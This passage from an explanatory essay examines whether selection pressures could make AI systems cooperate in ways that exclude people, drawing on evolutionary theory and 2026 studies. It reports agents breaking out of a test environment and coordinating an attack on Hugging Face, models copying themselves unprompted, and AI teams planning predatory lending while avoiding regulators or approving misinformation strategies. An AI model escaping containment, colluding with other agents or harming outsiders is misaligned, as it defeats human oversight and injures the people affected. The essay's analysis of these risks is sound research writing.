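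This is a reasonable account of where much deceptive text comes from, but it doesn't rule out selection. If a company chooses which version to release partly by how much testers like talking to it, it is selecting versions partly for the impression they make. In reply to a similar worry, Boudry says that companies retrain models they catch deceiving people. Such retraining selects against deception that the companies can detect.

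The *Proceedings* published a short version of Boudry's case in July 2026, together with *Reply to Boudry*. In the reply, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) argue that breeding can go wrong even while people remain in charge, because evaluators of complex AI systems will have to rely on the systems' outward behaviour, or phenotype, and will therefore miss rare but catastrophic failures.

A system that fails disastrously once in 100,000 tasks will get through a 10,000-task test without a disaster about 90% of the time. If customers give it a million tasks a day, it will cause about ten disasters a day. When this system scores slightly better on ordinary tasks than a safer rival, the developer will usually choose it and build its successors from it.

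Boudry answers that dog breeders also judged animals by their appearance and behaviour for thousands of years, without knowing about genes. But an owner will probably notice a dog's hidden flaw before the dog has many descendants, while a company can install the same flawed AI system in a million places on the day it passes its tests.

Müller and colleagues also cite reports that AI systems have copied themselves without explicit instructions to do so. They claim only that this ability could make an ecosystem scenario possible, not that it evolved. A reader commenting on Boudry's answer pointed to another incident, in which agents running on OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Both kinds of event are evidence that humans don't fully control AI systems, but an ecosystem scenario would also require the copies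 to survive, vary and reproduce again without help.

The remaining disagreement is partly about how much proof to require before acting. Müller and colleagues want regulation now because the worst outcome would be the collapse of society, while Boudry warns that excessive caution about nuclear energy and vaccines has caused deaths. Both sides would ban the release of self-replicating AI agents.

### An experiment in which nobody schemes

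Selection can produce harmful systems even if none of them is selfish or deceptive. Grant Ramsey and Juncheng Tao titled their 2026 paper in *Philosophy of Science* *Selfishness Is Not the Reason Evolutionary AI Is Dangerous*. Pilgrim and colleagues cite it among the warnings about uncontrolled AI evolution and give their own example from a simulated market.

The market had 20 agents, all running on Claude Sonnet 4.6. They differed only in their system prompt, the standing instruction that a model receives before each task. In each of 25 rounds, every agent had to multiply two pairs of five-digit numbers and subtract one product from the other. Agents started with 1,000 units of money and received 100 for any answer. The researchers replaced each agent that ran out of money with a new one, whose prompt was a rewritten version of a prompt from one of the five most profitable survivors.

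In one market, each wrong answer brought a fine of 500 units. An agent had to be right at least 80% of the time to avoid losing money, and three wrong answers in a row at the start made it bankrupt. The other market had no fines but charged 1 unit per token, a short piece of text that a language model reads or writes. An agent in that market lost money if it used more than 100 tokens per answer. For comparison, the researchers ran a neutral version without money, in which they removed two random agents each round and replaced them with rewritten copies of other random agents. They ran each version ten times.

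| Average of ten runs | Fines for errors | Charge for tokens | No selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, first round | 37% | 37% | 38% |
| Correct answers, last round | 94% | 10% | 67% |
| Tokens per answer, first round | 312 | 309 | 310 |
| Tokens per answer, last round | 443 | 160 | 383 |
| Original agents with descendants at the end | 5.1 | 1.3 | 6.7 |

Accuracy rose with fines for errors and collapsed with a charge for tokens. It also rose in the neutral version, which had no selection. That rise wasn't statistically significant, though it could reflect a mutation bias like the one suspected in the donor game. If we take the averages at face value, about half of the rise under fines would have happened without selection. Even so, accuracy ended significantly higher with fines than without selection, and significantly lower with a charge for tokens. Only the increase in tokens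 under fines could have come from rewriting alone.

Selection was strongest in the market that charged for tokens. In eight of its ten runs, all the final agents descended from one original agent. Their prompts contained phrases such as "You are a silent calculator", while prompts in the other market included instructions to work step by step and check calculations.

Accuracy fell, although nobody had selected for wrong answers, because it is correlated with token use. Correlated traits change together because they depend on the same mechanism, so a breeder who selects tall dogs also gets heavy ones. A language model calculates more reliably when it writes out the steps, which uses more tokens. Across all 1,751 agents, the correlation between accuracy and token use was 0.82. It was nearly as strong in the neutral version, so selection acted on a correlation already present in the model.

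The agents can't have planned any of this, because they were never told how the market paid or that they could go bankrupt, and they got no feedback on their answers. The result also limits Harris's suggestion about objective criteria. Token count is objective, and no agent can lower it by persuasion, but selecting on it still produced nearly useless agents. An objective measure protects people only if it covers everything they care about, or if the traits it leaves out don't get worse when it improves.

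The dispute between Müller and Boudry about intelligence and control is also about correlated traits. If ability and resistance to control depend on the same mechanism, selecting for ability will also increase resistance, even if every breeder wants docile systems. Pilgrim and colleagues show that such side effects can occur in AI agents, but the correlation between ability and resistance would have to be measured separately. They tested only one model on one kind of task, arithmetic, which they chose because they expected to find a correlation there.

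The agents in this market never interacted with one another, so the experiment doesn't test whether selection makes AI agents cooperate, though it is good evidence that selection can change them quickly. For cooperation, it matters whether people select single agents or groups. A company that selects single agents, by testing them one at a time and copying the best, can't see how each affects the agents it works with. If the company instead runs agents in teams and copies every member of the most productive team, it selects between groups, as Muir did with whole cages of hens.

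## Whether a cooperating group of AI systems would include people

Even if AI systems come under selection that favours cooperative groups, this helps people only if the groups include them, which is premise 6. The cells of a body cooperate closely, but the body eats other organisms and kills many of the bacteria that get into it.

### Conditions that favour cooperation

Many researchers expect advanced AI systems to seek power, because money, computers and influence are useful for almost any goal. Some writers answer that evolution has rewarded cooperators more than power-seekers, based partly on the biomass of ants, termites and people. They define cooperators as those who look for dealings that benefit both sides, and power-seekers as those who try to win conflicts in which one side gains what the other loses. They present the argument as speculative and list conditions under which an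 environment selects for cooperation. The table applies those conditions to AI systems and people.

| Condition | Among AI systems | Between AI systems and people |
|---|---|---|
| Other powerful parties exist | Met if several strong systems coexist | Met while people control things that AI systems need |
| The parties meet repeatedly, and can hurt but not easily destroy each other | Possible, since a deleted system may have copies elsewhere | Uncertain, since people can be killed and have no copies |
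| Their values overlap, or they gain from trade | Likely among copies of one model | Depends on training and on what people can offer |
| They can exchange a lot of information | Easy | Limited by how fast people read and speak |
| They can commit themselves in advance, by contract or by showing their code | Possible if they can understand code | People can sign contracts but have no code to show |

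Most of these conditions are easier to meet among AI systems than between AI systems and people. Even an environment that strongly favours cooperation could therefore produce cooperating groups of AI systems that exclude people.

Proponents of the argument accept part of this. They say that past selection for cooperation doesn't guarantee more of it, and that the task is to keep software under stronger selection for cooperating with people than for seeking power. They expect coalitions to detect power-seekers early and stop them. They also cite the Persian and Roman empires, which often let conquered peoples keep their religions and customs. Critics reply that this leniency was for peoples who surrendered. Even on the hopeful view, a coalition of very intelligent AI systems might respect human values no more than people respect the values of ants.

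Critics also point out that members of a group can cooperate to exploit outsiders. An army can do this to civilians, and people do it to cows and chickens. In most of the standard examples, such as tribes and insect colonies, the cooperators compete with those outside the group.

Symbiosis is the best counterexample, because it joins partners of different species, such as the insects described earlier and the bacteria they depend on. But each partner provides something the other needs, so the hopeful argument depends on what people could provide to AI systems.

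Cooperation depends on the ability to refuse. A person can use a hammer for any purpose, including cracking someone's skull. An AI system that helps every user with every request is cooperative in the same limited way. By contrast, the successful programs in Axelrod's tournaments retaliated against defectors.

### Why Hendrycks expects people to be left out

Hendrycks argues that the mechanisms that produce cooperation in nature would help AI systems cooperate with each other but not with people. He says reciprocity lasts only as long as people can benefit the AI systems. People rarely cooperate with ravens, for example, because ravens have little to offer them.

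Suppose an AI system and a person play tit for tat, and helping the person lowers the AI system's payoff by 1 unit while the person's help in return raises it by 3. Cooperation can last if the chance of another round is above one third. If the person's help adds only 1.25, the chance has to be above 80%. Once it adds less than 1, the AI system does better by refusing to help, however often the two meet. Cooperation may end even earlier if AI systems can predict when the person's help will fall below that level, for the same reason that it fails in a game with a known last round.

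Economists' standard reply is that two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at everything. Suppose that in an hour an AI system can write 100 reports or inspect 10 machines, while a person can write one report or inspect one machine. The AI system gives up ten reports for each machine it inspects, while the person gives up only one. If the AI system gives the person five reports for each inspection, both gain.

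The example assumes that the AI system can't take over the person's resources. If the land and energy that support the person could run a second copy of the AI system, that copy would inspect ten machines in the same hour. The AI system would then gain more by replacing the person than by trading with them. Trade protects people in this situation only if something else, such as law, protects their property.

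Reputation might protect people who have nothing to trade. AI systems could refuse to deal with a system that mistreats people, just as stern-judging players refuse to help someone with a bad reputation. But this requires a norm against mistreating people, and AI systems that could do without people would have no obvious need for one.

A habit of helping can also outlast its original advantage, so altruism towards people need not disappear with its benefits. Some people campaign against factory farming although chickens can't repay them, probably because a capacity for sympathy that evolved among people extends to animals. AI systems that learned to help people while people were useful might continue for similar reasons. However, selection would act against the habit if it led to fewer copies of the systems, and factory farming continues despite the campaigns.

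Hendrycks states Hamilton's rule backwards when he writes that "kin selection only happens when the cost-benefit ratio is greater than relatedness". Relatedness must exceed the ratio of cost to benefit, or *r* > *c*/*b*. Under his version, kin selection would favour costly help between complete strangers, since any positive ratio is greater than a relatedness of zero.

His conclusion still holds after the correction. If an AI system and a person are unrelated, kin selection wouldn't favour the AI system giving anything up to help the person, however much the person gains. Copies of the AI system would be closely related to one another, so kin selection would favour helping them instead.

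He adds that people are more closely related to cows than to AI systems, yet treat cows badly. But relatedness in Hamilton's sense concerns only the trait for helping, so sharing many genes with cows doesn't make a person's altruism towards them spread. For the same reason, learning from human writing doesn't make AI systems people's relatives in this sense.

Hendrycks argues that, under group selection, groups of people and AI systems would lose to groups of AI systems alone unless the people added something. Suppose nine AI agents together produce 45 units more than they use. If a person joins them, produces 2 units and uses 4, the surplus falls to 43 and the group grows more slowly than its rivals. If the person produces 6 units instead, the surplus rises to 47 and the group grows faster. Premise 6 can therefore hold only while people produce more than they use.

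Hendrycks also expects selection between groups to make AI systems hostile to outsiders, as chimpanzees are to neighbouring troops. But selection between groups doesn't always favour hostility. In Choi and Bowles's model, hostility spread along with altruism because it helped groups win wars, and AI systems that compete for customers may gain nothing from it. Even without hostility, a group of AI systems that took no account of people could leave them worse off by outbidding them for land and electricity.

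AI systems may not draw the boundary of their group between themselves and people. *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup* (2026) starts from the finding that people favour their own group even when the distinction between groups is arbitrary. It tests whether AI agents have the same bias, and whether it changes when they are told that their counterparts are human. Agents could learn such a bias from human writing, so finding one wouldn't show that selection had produced it.

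### Groups that can read their members' code

Critics of Hendrycks have replied that he underrates group selection among AI systems. Altruistic groups are vulnerable to selfish individuals who pretend to be altruists or arise among them by mutation. AI systems might be able to prevent both. They could detect pretenders by reading each other's source code, as the programs in a program equilibrium do. They would also have a reason to make sure any new systems they built shared their goals. Groups of altruists could then exclude selfish systems and outcompete groups that didn't exclude them.

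The main difficulty is that nobody can yet read a trained neural network in this way. Its code is mostly a very long list of numbers, and the list isn't enough to predict what the network will do in every situation. FairBot cooperates only after proving something about its opponent's behaviour, and no such proof is available for a large language model. Hendrycks suggests that neural networks could inspect other neural networks, but warns that they may remain too complex for people to understand.

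Partial inspection could still help. Suppose 10 of 1,000 systems are defectors, and an inspection catches 90% of defectors and wrongly rejects 5% of cooperators. The group admits one defector and about 940 cooperators, so the share of defectors falls from 1% to about 0.1%.

If the remaining defector and its descendants each leave 1.5 times as many copies per generation as a cooperator does, defectors make up about 12% of the group after 12 generations. Inspecting everyone again in each generation would prevent this if each inspection had an independent chance of catching each defector. But if the defector got in because it has a feature that the inspection always misses, its copies will have the same feature, and further inspections won't find them.

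AI systems can avoid the problem by admitting only exact copies of themselves, because a system can check that two files are identical without understanding either of them. CliqueBot uses this method, which has the drawback of shutting out harmless variants.

Neither method naturally includes people in the group. A person has no source code, so a group that cooperates only with members whose code it can read won't cooperate with people, just as it won't cooperate with unreadable software. Better code reading could make this worse, because AI systems that can verify each other have less need for partners they can't verify.

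"Altruist" can mean a system willing to help other group members or one willing to help people. Systems that select partners for willingness to help members can form a loyal group that harms everyone else, whereas those that select for willingness to help people can exclude systems that would exploit people. Reading each other's code makes either group more stable, and systems that faithfully pass on their goals will preserve whichever criterion they started with.

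But people could use the same tools. If inspectors could reliably read an AI system's plans, the system could make credible promises to people, even though people couldn't show it their own code. People could back their side of the agreement with contracts and courts.

### Copies of one model

Copies of a single model are an extreme case of relatedness. What follows is an inference from Hamilton's rule and not a measured result.

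Suppose half of all AI agents run on a model that helps its teammates and half on one that doesn't, with the same payoffs as in the earlier example with two groups of ten. If companies build each team from copies of one model, helpers leave 5 copies each and non-helpers only 1. Relatedness within teams is 1, and selection within a team doesn't oppose helping because all its members are the same. If companies instead fill large numbers of ten-member teams at random, the model that doesn't help spreads, as defectors did in random groups of ten.

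Using copies of one model has an effect similar to growing a body from one cell. An agent that shuts itself down to free computing power for another copy loses nothing in evolutionary terms, as long as the model keeps running elsewhere.

Identical copies don't necessarily cooperate, since two copies of a program that always defects will defect against each other. Agents that run on the same model can also differ in their instructions. Selection among such instructions quickly changed how the agents worked in Pilgrim and colleagues' simulated market. If a company copies the prompts of its best individual agents, a prompt that tells an agent to take credit for its teammates' work could spread in a team of otherwise identical agents. Relatedness therefore has to be calculated for whatever people or machines are copying, which in this example is the prompt.

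The evolutionary argument for cooperation among AI systems doesn't extend to people, because helping a person doesn't lead to more copies of the model unless that person can influence how often it is copied. In that case the model gains from an exchange, but the exchange lasts only as long as the person's influence.

Helping people could put a model at a disadvantage. Suppose one model doubles its number of copies each generation, while another spends some of its resources on people and multiplies its copies by only 1.8. If each starts with half the population, the model that helps people makes up about 26% of the population after ten generations.

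A model that cared about people might avoid this by putting all its resources into copying itself at first and helping people once the competition was over. This could work, but people would get nothing in the meantime, and the competition might not end. The delay would also keep selection from removing copies that had lost the intention to help, because until the help began they would behave just like copies that still had it.

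### Teams of agents and the people outside them

In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at Anthropic, tested how teams of AI agents treat people outside the team. They gave the same tasks to a single agent and to a team whose members had different roles, exchanged messages and worked towards a common goal. In the main comparison, every agent was a copy of Claude Opus 4.1.

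Each of the 12 tasks involved a conflict between a business goal and the interests of other people. In ten of them, the agents acted as consultants and wrote a proposal for a client. The researchers based these tasks on cases that ten American federal agencies had brought against companies. In the team, managers, specialists and interns emailed one another, while the single agent received a list of the same roles and had to simulate their discussion. Each version ran 15 times.

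In the other two tasks, each run 50 times, the agents wrote software. One program recommended news articles, and false articles tended to attract more views. The other decided which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost eight times as much as discharging one.

On average, the teams did better on the business goals and worse on ethics. For the consultancy tasks, a language model scored the proposals for business value and for how well they followed the principles Anthropic trains Claude on, so "ethics" in this study means agreement with a company's published standard. The software was scored on objective measures, such as the share of sepsis cases it missed.

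One client was a bank that wanted more profit from consumer loans. Shen and colleagues report that the single agent refused to target the most profitable customers because this would be predatory lending, and proposed financial health programmes instead. But the team planned to find customers in low-income areas, offer them loans that refinanced automatically, and attract less attention from regulators.

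| Scores from 0 to 1 | Single agent | Team |
|---|---|---|
| Business score, bank loans | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| Ethics score, bank loans | 1.00 | 0.35 |
| Ethics score from the language model, 74 proposals | 0.85 | 0.42 |
| Ethics score from human raters, the same 74 proposals | 0.72 | 0.38 |

Refusals explain only about a fifth of the single agents' lead in ethics scores. Single agents refused more tasks, and each refusal earned a perfect score, but on the original scale from 1 to 7 their lead was still 2.27 points without refusals, compared with 2.92 with them. The human raters, who didn't know which proposals came from teams, also found a large gap. They were workers recruited for the task, not experts in ethics, and they agreed only moderately with the language model about individual proposals (a correlation of 0.57).

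Shen and colleagues identify two likely reasons for the gap. First, each agent worked on a narrow part of the task, such as a web search or a financial projection, so it tended to ignore the effects on outsiders. Second, some agents did raise ethical concerns about outsiders, but their teammates ignored their emails and then stopped writing to them, much as other groups exclude free riders.

Reviewers didn't solve the problem in the software teams. In one run of the news task, an agent proposed a strategy of recommending as much misinformation as possible. The agent responsible for approving it had written a more balanced program itself, but approved the proposal without mentioning that the two conflicted.

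The gap in ethics scores between single agents and teams also depends on the model. With the newer Claude Opus 4.5, it shrank from 0.48 to 0.05 in the consultancy tasks and from 0.15 to 0.01 in the sepsis task. It stayed at 0.14 in the news task, where single agents and teams improved by the same amount. Two of OpenAI's models had no consistent gap. GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics even when it worked alone, and teams using GPT-5-mini often failed to send emails in the right format. Cooperation between AI agents therefore doesn't have to harm outsiders, and training can reduce the harm.

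The study is direct evidence that a group of well-trained agents can treat outsiders worse than one such agent does alone. It doesn't show AI systems uniting against people in general, since each team was working for a human client. It also didn't involve selection, because no team produced copies of itself.

A client could easily add selection by reusing the more successful design. A bank that looked only at the business score would choose the team, which scored 0.80 to the single agent's 0.10. If the bank added the business and ethics scores, the team would still win by 1.15 to 1.10. The single agent would win only if the bank gave ethics at least 8% more weight than business. The scales are somewhat arbitrary, but the example shows that some concern for outsiders may not be enough to change which system spreads.

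Agents have also cooperated against outsiders without anyone assigning them to a team. In July 2026, about 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work in isolation took part in the attack on Hugging Face, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) and *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), an essay by Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators. The incident is evidence that agents can organise themselves on a large scale, but it isn't evidence of selection, because it doesn't show whether cooperative agents leave more copies than others.

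### What could tie people in

Control over copying is the most direct tie, and the one the domestication argument relies on. As long as people decide which systems to copy, a system can gain by serving them even if it could manage without them. But this protects only the people whose interests affect the decision. In the loan task, the bank would choose the system and the borrowers would bear the harm. Control over copying would protect the borrowers only if they, or someone acting for them, could block a system that harmed them.

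Mutual dependence is a second tie between people and AI systems. AI systems need chips, power stations and repairs, which people currently provide. But this dependence could become one-sided, unlike that between the cells of a body, because each task people hand over increases their reliance on AI systems and reduces the systems' reliance on them.

Law can protect people whose work is no longer valuable. Property law can stop an AI system from taking the resources of the less productive person in the earlier trade example, and liability can make the bank pay for harm to its borrowers. Hendrycks considers institutions among the more promising remedies, including ones that unite cooperators to stop defectors from exploiting others. He also discusses artificial consciences, separate modules that block an agent's immoral actions. If AI systems do most of the enforcement, these arrangements protect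 people only as long as the enforcers treat harm to a person as a violation.

The closest tie would be shared reproduction, like that of mitochondria and their host cells. Paul Rainey, who studied the floating mats of bacteria, thinks people and AI systems could form a similar composite. His paper *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* (2023) argues that the main requirement is for children to inherit the interactions with AI that affected their parents' fitness. AI devices wouldn't have to reproduce physically, since copying the algorithms from the parents' device to the child's would be enough.

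If AI assistants were copied only when parents passed them on to their children, one to each child, an assistant that helped its users raise 2.2 children on average would leave more copies than one whose users raised 1.8. The interests of assistant and family would coincide, at least on the number of children. Selection would favour assistants that led to larger families, whether or not those families were happier.

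The tie weakens if assistants can also spread between families. If the assistant with 1.8 copies by inheritance gains another 1.0 because strangers download it, it leaves 2.8 copies, more than the more helpful assistant. Transmissible cancers benefit in the same way when they spread from one host to another.

Speed is another problem, because software that changes once a year would go through about 25 versions in a human generation. Selection among versions could therefore alter the assistants long before selection among families had much effect. A composite would need rules limiting copying and changes outside the family, and people would have to enforce them.

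In *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, Rainey (2026) compares three ways people and AI could become more closely linked. In the first, AI systems never reproduce but influence which people have children, so no human-AI composite reproduces. In the second, AI systems form their own lineages and partner with people, and policing or partner choice would be needed to keep the two sides' interests aligned. In the third, parents pass AI systems on to their children. Rainey considers the third the clearest candidate for a major transition, but calls his analysis speculative.

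People and AI systems are probably far from merging into a single unit. Shi (2026), in *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*, ranks their relationships on five levels, from using a simple tool to sharing a system of thought in which both maintain and revise the same memories. He describes the highest level as "not established". He also warns against mistaking dependence for union, since a person may be unable to find the way without a navigation system that is still just a tool. Shi is mainly concerned with shared thinking, which could increase without people and AI systems coming to reproduce as a unit.

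Companies might become composites sooner than families do. Most firms grow without reproducing, but Rainey suggests AI could change this. If a firm's routines, knowledge and training methods were stored in an AI system, the firm's owners could copy that system to a new place and recruit people to work with it. The descendant firm would resemble its parent closely enough for markets to select among such firms. Rainey expects these firms would hire and keep people according to how well those people followed the AI system's routines.

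In that case, people would be members of a cooperating group, so premise 6 would hold, but membership doesn't guarantee good treatment. When the ancestors of complex cells merged, one partner gave rise to the nucleus, which controls the cell, and the other became the mitochondrion, which lost most of its genes. Rainey points out that having created AI wouldn't entitle people to the controlling position, because selection on the composite of people and AI wouldn't depend on where its parts came from.
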